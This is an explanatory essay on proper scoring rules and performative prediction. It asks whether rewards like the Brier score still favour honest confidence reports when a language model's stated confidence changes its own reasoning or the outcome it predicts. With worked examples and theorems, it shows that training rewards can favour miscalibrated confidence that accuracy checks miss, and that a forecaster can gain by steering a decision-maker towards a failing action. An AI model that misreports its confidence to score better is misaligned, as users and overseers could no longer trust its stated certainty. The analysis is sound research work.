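# Do proper scoring rules still reward honesty when a language model's stated confidence changes what it describes?

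## Scoring rules and how language models are trained to state confidence

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists devised the early ones to grade forecasts of rain, and economists, psychologists and the organisers of forecasting tournaments later adopted them. Some scoring rules are called proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Researchers now use these rules to train large language models to say how likely their answers are to be right.

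The incentive to report honestly depends on the forecaster being unable to change the event. A weather forecaster meets this condition because a forecast doesn't change the weather. A language model may not meet it, since its stated confidence can affect what it writes next and it chooses the answer whose correctness it is rating. Whether a scoring rule still rewards honesty then depends on how the model affects the outcome and how its developers train it.

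### Reports, beliefs and scores

The *report*, written q, is the model's stated probability that its answer is correct. The *belief* is the probability that the model's own information supports, which can differ from the report. The *outcome* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The gap between report and belief worried weather services early on. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was a score based on squared errors. In the form used here, the Brier score is minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version counted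 errors as positive, and the literature still uses both signs.)

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. A report of 70% scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry, so its expected score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. A report of 90% scores −0.01 if it rains and −0.81 if it stays dry, which lowers the expected score to −0.25. Although rain is more likely, the higher report gains only 0.08 if it rains and loses 0.32 if it stays dry.

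In general, if p is the true probability and q is the stated one, the expected Brier score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is 0.2² = 0.04 in this example. The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so a forecaster who cannot affect the event can maximize the expected score only by honestly reporting q = p.

Many reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. The table gives the same forecaster's expected scores under the Brier score, the logarithmic score (the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened) and absolute error.

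| Report, when the belief is 70% | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Minus the absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 100% | −0.30 | minus infinity | −0.30 |

Absolute error rewards the forecaster for claiming certainty. The scores in the other two columns are highest when the report is honest. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

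MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that infinitely many scoring rules are proper for yes-or-no events, and that they differ in how heavily they penalize different mistakes. The Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally anywhere between 0 and 1. The logarithmic score penalizes errors far more heavily near 0 and 1, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

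A proper rule can also fail to encourage honesty if the reward doesn't rise in proportion to the score. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs football prediction tournaments, and MacKay was leading the first one with a few games to go. To protect the lead, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones calculated for those games. The score was proper, but the prize went to whoever came first, so honest forecasts were a bad strategy.

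### Calibration

Strict propriety concerns the incentive behind a single forecast, whereas *calibration* is measured over many. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Brier published an early calibration check on 85 rain forecasts. Rain became more frequent as the forecast probability rose, but it followed only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more.

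The usual summary of a language model's calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Answers are grouped by similar confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its success rate, weighted by group size. For example, a model might give 60 answers at 90% confidence and get 42 right, then give 40 answers at 60% confidence and get 24 right. The first group has a gap of 20 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

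A model can easily get a low ECE without its stated confidence being useful. If it is right 60% of the time and attaches "60%" to every answer, its ECE is zero, but its user learns nothing about which answers to trust. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish between cases. In an example of Brier's, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored −0.21 in the convention used here. The actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at about −0.10.

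### How a language model comes to state a number

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. A number it wrote earlier is therefore input to the next step, just as the user's question is.

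The first and longest stage of training already uses a strictly proper scoring rule. The model predicts the next token of existing text, and its training loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Because the text already exists, the prediction cannot change the outcome, and the ordinary theory of proper scoring rules applies.

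A model can also state its confidence as part of the text it writes. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a number for its confidence, each marked off by tags. The model generates this number as text, and nothing in the way it works forces the number to agree with the probabilities it computed for the tokens of its answer.

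Those token probabilities are not a safe substitute either. When Damani and colleagues used the average probability of the answer's tokens as a confidence estimate, the ECE was 0.36 on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The model had usually settled on its answer in the preceding reasoning, which raised the probabilities.

### What the reward pays for

After this first stage, developers typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For reasoning tasks, the reward is commonly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that maximises this reward guesses whenever its chance of being right is above zero, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue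 in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so it doesn't directly train the model to state its confidence accurately.

Damani and colleagues used the right-or-wrong reward to train a model with seven billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA. They had removed some of the needed paragraphs, so many questions left room for doubt. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model was still wrong on 37% of the questions, and its average squared error was also 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that claimed complete certainty every time would produce the same numbers. The stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, with almost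 no change in accuracy.

Guessing remains common in leading models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a benchmark of factual questions that models may decline to answer. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. In September 2026, the firm put this rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for the model's predecessor. The test measures only behaviour, so it leaves open how much of the guessing comes from right-or-wrong rewards.

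One possible correction is to penalize wrong answers. Wu and colleagues tried a reward that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold stated in the prompt. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. But the threshold barely affected how often their four-billion-parameter model declined, and the model declined too often even when the threshold was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty.

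The two research groups had more success when they asked the model to state its confidence as a number and scored that number. This rewards the model for distinguishing answers it should be 55% sure of from those it should be 95% sure of, which a reward for correctness alone does not do. Both groups ended up adding a Brier term to the reward for correctness.

### The assumption behind the theory

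Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, writing that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit him with the first clear statement of propriety. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote his assumption in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, where they aim to do without it.

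In a later letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the setting, in which a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities the weatherman gave and the weather that followed. The first problem is to get the weatherman to reveal what they actually think. The client is free to act on the forecast and earns more or less depending on the action and the weather, but neither the client nor the weatherman can affect the weather.

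McCarthy was writing about weathermen, so applying this assumption to language models is an inference. When a model answers a question and rates its own answer, the event is "this answer is correct", and the model can influence that event in at least four ways.

A stated confidence can change what it describes most directly through the model's later reasoning. If a model states its confidence before it has finished working, the number becomes part of the text it continues from. After writing that it is 30% sure, the model might recheck a step or stop trying, and either would change its chance of answering correctly. The inflated token probabilities that Damani and colleagues found are indirect evidence for such an effect. They show earlier text shifting later probabilities, although that earlier text was a chosen answer, not a stated confidence.

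The model also chooses its answer. If the reward is the Brier score alone and the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving that answer with an honest confidence of 70% earns −0.21 on average. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero earns a perfect 0, so the model scores better by giving a worthless answer and rating it honestly. Damani and colleagues raise this worry and prove that adding a reward for correctness to the Brier term removes it. In this case the model influences what it is forecasting through its choice of answer, not through its stated confidence. This is why it matters that McCarthy's wording rules out any influence by the forecaster, not only influence by the forecast.

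Training works more slowly. Each update changes the weights that produce both the answers and the confidence, so a report of 60% that was accurate early in training may be too low a few thousand examples later. Damani and colleagues observe that the model's confidence has to keep adapting as its performance improves. They hypothesize that this continual adaptation may even help the model stay calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

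Finally, people act on forecasts. Boeken and colleagues give the examples of a heavy traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads and a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose measures that stop the rise. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an AI whose stock price predictions lead people to buy or sell. A language model whose forecasts reach many readers can also change the outcomes it predicts.

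### The response function

A stated confidence can change the outcome it describes, through the model's later reasoning or through people who read it. The *response function* f(q) describes this effect as the probability that the model is correct once it has reported q. For a forecast about the outside world, f(q) is the probability that the event happens once the forecaster has announced q.

We can draw a graph with the forecaster's report on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. If McCarthy's assumption holds, the graph is a flat line, because the probability is the same whatever the forecaster says. If the report changes the probability, the line tilts or bends.

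Oesterheld and colleagues draw such a curve for a bank run. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank, and those customers read the newspaper. The chance of a run is about 8% if the AI announces 0%, about 25% if it announces 30%, and about 95% if it announces 100%. The curve crosses the diagonal, where the announced probability equals the resulting chance of a run, at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these three announcements would be accurate once published.

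## The best-scoring report when the report changes the outcome

In the bank-run example, announcing 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate, but none of these gives the AI its best expected Brier score. The expected score is −0.09 for announcing 10% or 90%, and −0.24 for 60%. If the AI announces 100%, the chance of a run rises to about 95% and the expected score is −0.05. So the best-scoring announcement slightly overstates the risk and makes a run almost certain, even though the AI could have accurately announced 10%.

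An accurate announcement of this kind is a *fixed point*, a report q that is true once made, so f(q) = q. The *best-scoring report* has the highest expected score, counting its effect on the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this report "performatively optimal" and show that it can differ from the fixed point. The two are the same if the report has no effect on the outcome and the scoring rule is strictly proper.

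### Why a small misreport pays

When the report affects the outcome, f(q) takes the place of the true probability p in the expected Brier score:

expected score = −f(q)(1 − f(q)) − (q − f(q))²

The second term is still the penalty for misreporting, but the first term now depends on the report too. The first term is −0.25 when the outcome is a coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. Boeken and colleagues note that an honest forecaster typically scores higher on easier forecasting problems. A forecaster whose report influences the outcome can make its own problem easier.

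Suppose a language model's confidence helps it a little, so that when it reports q, its chance of being right is f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q. The honest report is 75%, because 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. If the model reports 76% instead, its chance of being right rises to 75.2%. The report is now 0.8 percentage points too high, which adds only 0.00006 to the expected penalty when squared. But the outcome has also become slightly more predictable, which lowers the expected penalty by 0.001, about 16 times as much.

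This happens near almost any fixed point. The penalty grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain from a more predictable outcome is roughly proportional to the misreport, so the gain is larger when the misreport is small. The best-scoring report is the one where another small step away from honesty would add as much penalty as gain.

### The size of the error

The same reasoning works for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest report of q, and let g(q) be the slope of G at q. Gneiting and Raftery showed that a forecaster who reports q when the true probability is p has an expected score of G(q) + g(q)(p − q), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at q. Strict propriety means that G curves upwards, so the tangent lies below G everywhere except at q. A forecaster who cannot change p therefore gets the highest expected score by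 reporting p.

If the report changes the outcome, f(q) again replaces p:

expected score = G(q) + g(q)(f(q) − q)

To find the best report, differentiate with respect to q. The first term gives g(q). The second gives g′(q)(f(q) − q) + g(q)(f′(q) − 1), by the product rule. The two plain g(q) terms cancel, which leaves

slope of the expected score = g′(q)(f(q) − q) + g(q)f′(q)

If the best-scoring report lies strictly between 0 and 1, this slope must be zero there, so

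q − f(q) = g(q)f′(q) / g′(q)

Oesterheld and colleagues derive the general version, for any number of possible outcomes.

The left side is how much the report overstates the true success rate. On the right, f′(q) measures how strongly the report influences the outcome. The slope g(q) is also the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong one, which is what the model gains by being right. g′(q) measures how severely the rule penalizes small misreports near q. The error is therefore large when the report has a lot of influence and the model has a lot to gain, and small when the rule penalizes small misreports heavily.

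For the Brier score, G(q) = q² − q, g(q) = 2q − 1 and g′(q) = 2. The error becomes

q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − 1/2)

A report of 50% scores −0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model gains nothing from either outcome. Above 50% it scores better if the answer is right, and below 50% it scores better if the answer is wrong. On hard questions, the Brier score on its own can therefore reward the model for making a correct answer less likely. For example, if the true success rate is f(q) = 0.2 + 0.2q when the model reports q, the honest report is 25%, but the best-scoring report is 16.7%, which lowers the true success rate to 23.3%.

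The size of the error depends on the scoring rule. With f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, a report of 83.3% gets the best expected Brier score, but it is 6.7 points above the resulting success rate. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is 80.6%, which is 4.5 points too high.

The formula doesn't apply when the best report is 0% or 100%, as in the bank-run example. Under the Brier score, this is always the case if f is a straight line with a slope above 1/2.

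### What the correctness bonus changes

Damani and colleagues add a *correctness bonus*, an extra reward of 1 for a right answer, to stop a model from scoring well by giving worthless answers and stating zero confidence in them. They prove that the best strategy is then to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true chance of being right.

Their theorem assigns each answer a success probability, p, that doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. The bonus then adds p to the expected reward of every report, so it can't affect which report is best. Assuming that p is independent of the report is reasonable for their format, in which the model states its confidence after answering. The assumption fails if the model states its confidence first and that number affects the work that follows.

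In that case the bonus adds f(q), which changes with the report. The model now stands to gain 2q from being right, compared with 2q − 1 under the Brier score alone. At a report of 75%, this triples the amount at stake, from 0.5 to 1.5. The error of an interior best-scoring report becomes

q − f(q) = f′(q)q

Under the Brier score alone, a report's influence on the outcome caused an error at every report except 50%, but with the bonus it can distort any report above zero, including 50%.

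The bonus is meant to give the model an incentive to raise its chance of being right. But the reward is the same whether the model does this by finding a better answer or by stating a number that changes how it works. A smaller bonus would weaken both incentives. With a bonus of 0.5, an honest answer that has a 30% chance of being right earns −0.06 on average, while a worthless answer rated at zero earns 0. A bonus of 1 is the smallest that never favours the worthless answer.

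In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent that earns a score for accuracy and also benefits if its report leads someone to approve a decision. They note that this added benefit is known to prevent truthful reporting from being optimal unless the approval rule is a straight-line function of the report. Unlike that benefit, which depends directly on the report, the correctness bonus depends only on whether the answer is right, so it distorts the report only if the report affects the answer.

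### Two worked examples

The two response functions below are invented examples of plausible ways a stated confidence might affect later reasoning. Applying them to language models is an inference from results about forecasters.

In the first case, stated confidence improves accuracy. A model that says it is confident might follow its chosen method through, while one that expresses doubt might keep switching methods. Let f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, as before, so the honest report is 75%. Under the Brier score alone, the error formula gives 0.8q − 0.6 = 0.2(q − 0.5), so q = 0.5/0.6, or 83.3%. With the bonus, it gives 0.8q − 0.6 = 0.2q, so q = 1, which means the model reports 100% confidence but is right 80% of the time.

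In the second example, a model that has just written a low number might check its work, so let its chance of being right be f(q) = 0.9 − 0.4q. The honest report solves 1.4q = 0.9, which gives 64.3%. Under the Brier score alone, the best report solves 1.4q − 0.9 = −0.4(q − 0.5), so q = 1.1/1.8, or 61.1%. With the bonus, it solves 1.4q − 0.9 = −0.4q, which gives a report of 50%, although the model is then right 70% of the time.

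| Response function | Report | True success rate | Expected Brier score | Expected Brier score plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence helps | 75% (honest) | 75% | −0.188 | 0.563 |
| Confidence helps | 83.3% (best for Brier alone) | 76.7% | **−0.183** | 0.583 |
| Confidence helps | 100% (best with bonus) | 80% | −0.200 | **0.600** |
| Low confidence triggers checking | 64.3% (honest) | 64.3% | −0.230 | 0.413 |
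| Low confidence triggers checking | 61.1% (best for Brier alone) | 65.6% | **−0.228** | 0.428 |
| Low confidence triggers checking | 50% (best with bonus) | 70% | −0.250 | **0.450** |

The bonus triples the misreport in the first example, from 6.7 points to 20, and more than quadruples it in the second, from 4.4 points to 20. The dishonest report's advantage over the honest one also grows in both examples, from less than 0.005 under the Brier score alone to about 0.04 with the bonus. Noise in training could easily hide the smaller advantage. The larger one is more likely to affect which report the model learns, though that also depends on the training method.

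The results for the Brier score alone match an example in which Perdomo and colleagues predict the toss of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin would land heads with probability 1/2 + μ after a prediction of 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction changes this probability by ε points. The fixed point is then 1/2 + μ/(1 − ε), and the best-scoring prediction is 1/2 + μ/(1 − 2ε). Both examples above have μ = 0.2, with ε = 0.2 when confidence helps and ε = −0.4 when low confidence triggers checking.

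### When the dishonest report improves accuracy

In both examples the dishonest report makes the model more accurate. With the bonus, the success rate rises from 75% to 80% in the first example and from 64.3% to 70% in the second.

This isn't a coincidence. With the bonus, the expected reward simplifies to

f(q)² − (q − f(q))²

which is the square of the success rate minus the square of the misreport. An honest report has no misreport, so its reward is just its success rate squared. A dishonest report can match that only if its success rate is at least as high. So whatever the shape of f, the best-scoring report never makes the model less accurate than an honest report would.

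A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore see nothing wrong. A calibration check would show a problem, since the ECE would be 0.20 in both examples if every question followed the same response function. But the developer couldn't identify the cause from the ECE, because the first model would look like an ordinary overconfident model and the second like an ordinary underconfident one.

Some of these errors are easy to correct. If a model always says 50% when it is right 70% of the time, its users can learn to read "50%" as 70%. But this doesn't work when questions with different success rates get the same report. Suppose confidence helps as in the first example, but questions differ in difficulty, so that f(q) = a + 0.2q, with a higher a for easier questions. With the bonus, the best report is 100% for every question on which the honest report would be 75% or more. A question with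 a true success rate of 80% and one with a rate of 95% would both get "100%", and users couldn't tell them apart by adjusting that number.

Without the bonus, a dishonest forecast can lead to a worse outcome. Boeken and colleagues give an example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm, in which a forecaster rates two possible actions and a decision-maker takes the one with the higher forecast. The first action succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.19. The false forecast is never scored, because the decision-maker doesn't take the first action.

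A language model that rates several methods before choosing one might have the same incentive, since it could score better by choosing a method that predictably fails. In this example, a bonus of 1 for success removes the incentive, because honest forecasts would then score 0.25 and the false one only 0.06. The bonus stops the model from gaining by making its work worse, but gives it more reason to misreport its confidence when doing so makes its work better.

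### How general the problem is

These examples use the Brier score and straight-line response functions, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reports best for every response function. For any such rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function whose only fixed point is that number, and show that another report scores higher than the fixed point.

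Their proof starts with the case where the outcome's probability always equals the forecast, so that f(q) = q and every report is accurate. Since G curves upwards, some reports earn a higher honest score than the chosen fixed point. The proof then tilts the graph of f slightly, so that only the chosen point remains accurate. If the tilt is small enough, the scores change so little that one of the other reports still scores higher.

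For example, take the Brier score and let f(q) = 0.03 + 0.95q. The only fixed point is 60%, which has an expected score of −0.24. If the model reports 95%, the event happens about 93% of the time and the expected score is −0.06. The 95% report is slightly wrong, but it scores better because it makes the outcome much more predictable.

This result does not show whether such cases are rare. A second theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues covers response functions drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves. With probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both best-scoring and accurate.

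This follows from the error formula. At a fixed point, q − f(q) is zero, so g(q)f′(q) must also be zero for the report to be the best one. For a yes-or-no outcome, either the response function must be flat where it crosses the diagonal, or it must cross where the model scores the same whichever outcome occurs, which is at 50% under the Brier score. A randomly drawn smooth curve has no chance of meeting either condition exactly.

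The theorem has three limits. It excludes reports of 0% and 100%, which can be both accurate and best-scoring. It also doesn't cover a forecaster whose report has no influence on the outcome, because the random family gives perfectly flat curves zero probability. And it sets no minimum size for the error. If a model's stated confidence barely affects its reasoning, its best-scoring report might be wrong by only a thousandth of a point, which is too small to matter.

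*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches similar conclusions for a case in which the true probability drifts towards the forecast, as it might when a forecast of high inflation leads people to buy early. Under strictly proper rules, the original probability is the best report only if it is 0%, 50% or 100%. Forecasters otherwise have an incentive to overstate probabilities above 50% and understate those below. The errors go the other way when a very confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as it might if a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory is forecast as nearly certain. They also go that way when low confidence triggers checking. In the drift case, Chan compared the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules numerically, with an added penalty for misreporting, and found that no rule kept reports closest to the truth for every starting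 probability.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader negative result for forecasts that affect which circumstances arise, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. Under mild conditions, no scoring rule of the usual kind gives its highest expected score to a correct forecast in every such situation, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through those circumstances. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect their targets, likewise concludes that the optimal point need not be *stable*, meaning best when the outcome probabilities it produced are held fixed. Under a strictly proper rule, every stable report is a fixed point.

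### How large the errors are in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations to estimate the size of the errors, beginning with yes-or-no outcomes and straight-line response functions. They found fairly large errors even when the forecaster had little influence. For example, suppose that each extra point of reported probability raises the true probability by only 0.1 points and that the honest report is 90%. The error formula then gives 95% as the report with the best expected Brier score, although the event would happen only 90.5% of the time after that report.

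They then simulated 1,000 worlds with five possible outcomes each. For each world, they drew five probability distributions uniformly at random, one for each outcome. The forecaster's report set the weights for averaging these distributions, and the average gave the true probabilities. They searched each world for the report that scored best under a quadratic rule equivalent to the Brier score. They stopped 52 searches that took more than 120 seconds, which left 948 usable runs.

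The best report was a mean distance of 0.100 from the resulting probabilities (median 0.076) and 0.152 from the fixed point (median 0.092). Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps for the five outcomes. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives a distance of about 0.100. By the same measure, the best Brier report in the first worked example is 0.094 from the resulting probabilities and 0.118 from the fixed point.

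The strength of the forecaster's influence explained only part of the variation, with a correlation of about 0.31 with the first measure of error. In Oesterheld and colleagues' supplementary results, the error correlated more strongly, at 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from a report that gives all five outcomes equal probability. This fits the error formula, since under the Brier score a forecaster can gain more by influencing the outcome as the report moves away from an even split.

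These simulations show that substantial errors don't require strange response functions, since the best report can be wrong by several points even when f is a simple average with one accurate report. But they don't show how wrong a language model's reports would be. The simulated forecasters had a great deal of influence over the outcome. Its average strength was about 0.56, calculated from the fitted line that Oesterheld and colleagues publish, where 1 would mean that a change in the report can shift the outcome probabilities by just as much. The forecasters also knew exactly how their reports would affect the outcome and calculated the best report directly. A language model might have far less influence, or might never discover that it has any.

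A model's response function may not be a straight line either. Suppose a model rechecks its answer only if it states a confidence below 70%, and rechecking raises its success rate from 60% to 80%. No report is then accurate, because any number below 70% is too low and any number from 70% up is too high. The error formula doesn't help, because f jumps at 70% and is flat everywhere else. The Brier score, with or without the bonus, favours a report just below 70%, the highest number that still triggers the check.

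## What counts as a truthful report when reporting changes the belief

So far, an honest report has meant one that is accurate once made. In everyday life, people also count as honest if they say what they believed just before they spoke. When speaking changes the belief, the honest number can differ between these two definitions, and a speaker who wants to end up with the most accurate belief may have to report a third number.

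### Three standards of truthfulness

Suppose a climber has a 70% chance of finishing a hard route if she says nothing about it. Telling her partner that her chance is q affects her resolve, so her chance becomes f(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q, as in the earlier example where confidence helps. (The numbers are invented, and saying nothing happens to have the same effect as saying 50%.) She knows how her words affect her, so once she has said q, she believes her chance is f(q).

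She could state her *prior belief*, the 70% she held before speaking, but saying so raises her chance to 74%, and her belief rises with it. She could instead state the *fixed point*, 75%, which she still believes after saying it. Or she could say whatever leaves her with the *most accurate belief*. Her belief after speaking always matches her chance, so its expected Brier score is −f(q)(1 − f(q)). This score improves as the chance moves away from 50%, and saying 100% moves it furthest.

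| Standard | What she says | What she then believes | Expected Brier score of that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior belief | 70% | 74% | −0.192 |
| Fixed point | 75% | 75% | −0.188 |
| Most accurate belief | 100% | 80% | −0.160 |

The best-scoring report, 83.3%, differs from all of these because it comes from scoring what she says, while the table is based on scoring what she believes. This distinction disappears if the belief itself changes the event without being announced, as in the philosophers' cases below.

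The standard in the last row is appealing because the climber ends up less uncertain about the climb. It may still seem odd to call it a standard of truthfulness, since she says 100% and believes 80%.

The prior belief is also hard to pin down because it depends on what the climber foresees. If she plans to say 70% and foresees the effect, she already believes 74%. If she then plans to say 74%, her belief moves to 74.8%. Planning to say 74.8% moves it to 74.96%, and further revisions converge to 75%. The prior belief and the fixed point can therefore coincide for someone who fully foresees their own report and its effect, but they differ for someone who hasn't yet decided to speak or doesn't realise that speaking matters.

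Oesterheld and colleagues use the fixed point as their standard of honesty because other people can act on a report that meets it. If the gap between a report and the probability that results from it can be any size, listeners can't draw any useful conclusion from the report.

### When an accurate report exists

This standard is useful only if an accurate report is possible. Boeken and colleagues treat a correct forecast as a fixed point, citing two 1954 papers, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by the social scientist Herbert Simon.

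A fixed point always exists if the response function is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. On a graph for a yes-or-no event, the curve can't be below the diagonal at a report of 0%, because no probability is negative, and it can't be above the diagonal at 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to get the same guarantee.

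Continuity allows more than one fixed point. A second theorem, due to Banach, guarantees only one if the probability always changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of any change in the report. Treutlein and Hudson note in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that, under this condition, a forecaster who keeps replacing the planned report with the probability it would produce will converge to the fixed point from any starting point. The climber's revisions from 70% to 75% are an example.

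The bank-run curve fails Banach's condition because, near its fixed point at 60%, each extra point in the announcement raises the chance of a run by about 1.2 points. If the newspaper's AI considers announcing 70%, it finds that the chance of a run would then be about 72%, and further corrections move the forecast up towards 90%. If it starts at 50%, corrections move the forecast down towards 10%.

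If the response function jumps, there may be no fixed point. In a simplified version of their Covid-19 example, Boeken and colleagues assume that governments impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a high case count exceeds 50%, and that distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% then prevents a high case count, and any forecast of 50% or below guarantees one, so every possible forecast is wrong. The model that rechecked its answer only when its stated confidence was below 70% also had no fixed point.

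A *self-defeating* forecast makes itself wrong. One forecast can be self-defeating even when another would be accurate, so a single failure doesn't show that accurate forecasting was impossible. In the Covid-19 example, every forecast is self-defeating, so accurate forecasting is impossible.

Uncertainty can smooth out a jump. Oesterheld and colleagues define f in terms of what the forecaster believes, and average over anything the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose governments will act at some threshold between 40% and 60%, and the forecaster considers every value in that range equally likely. The forecaster's probability of many cases then falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%. A forecast of 50% is a fixed point, because the forecaster then thinks governments are as likely to act as not. This forecast honestly expresses the forecaster's uncertainty, although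 someone who knew the threshold could still prove it wrong.

The forecaster can also avoid the problem by forecasting cases separately with and without distancing. "Many cases if there is no distancing, few if there is" remains true whatever the forecaster says, because the forecast affects cases only through the decision to impose distancing.

### Beliefs that change the world

Philosophers have studied the same problem with beliefs in place of reports. In *epistemic decision theory*, they evaluate *credences*, or degrees of belief, much as economists evaluate choices, with accuracy as the payoff. In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves challenged this approach with cases in which a credence affects what it is about. Konek and Levinstein (2017) set out three of these cases in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* and defend the theory against them.

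In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and Alice can't hide how confident she is. If her credence that she'll be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. A credence of 90% therefore gives her a 10% chance, and only a credence of 50% is accurate.

In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of success equals his credence that he'll succeed, so whatever credence he has is accurate.

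In the third case, the *Garden of Epistemic Imps*, Emily sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and if her credence that the first child is there is x, each of them will come out with probability 1 − x/2. If she believes what she sees, x is 1 and each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she can persuade herself that the child in front of her doesn't exist, x is 0 and all ten will come out, which she can predict perfectly.

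Konek and Levinstein calculate the total expected squared error of Emily's eleven credences as 1 + 3x − 1.5x², where x is her credence that the child she sees is there and her credences about the other ten children match their chances. If she is certain the child is there, the total is 2.5, because her other ten credences are each 0.5 and each adds 0.25. If she is certain the child is not there, the total is only 1. By this measure, denying the child she sees gives a lower expected error whenever the summerhouse holds more than four children.

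Epistemic decision theory has *evidential* and *causal* versions. In the evidential version, people evaluate a credence by how accurate they should expect to be, given that they hold it. In the causal version, they evaluate it by how accurate adopting it would make them. In these three cases the credence is evidence about the chances because it causes them, so the two versions agree.

| Case | Credences that match the chances | Credences with the best expected accuracy |
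|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | Any | 0% or 100% |
| Imps | 100% for the visible child, 50% for each of the others | 0% for the visible child, 100% for each of the others |

Alice faces no conflict because her fixed point is at 50%, where she gains nothing under the Brier score by influencing the outcome. Greaves found Leap harder. Certainty would make Bob's credence match the truth perfectly, but any other credence would also match the chance it produced. In Imps, Greaves argued, any plausible theory that values only overall accuracy would imply that Emily should deny there is a child in plain view in exchange for greater accuracy overall. If that denial is irrational, rational belief can't just be a matter of maximizing accuracy.

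The evidential and causal versions give different results when a credence is only a sign of the outcome. Suppose Bob's confidence has no effect on his jump but reflects his fitness so closely that people with credence x succeed with probability x. In the evidential version, he still does best with certainty, because being certain would be evidence that he is accurate. In the causal version, he has no reason to become certain, because changing his confidence wouldn't make him fitter.

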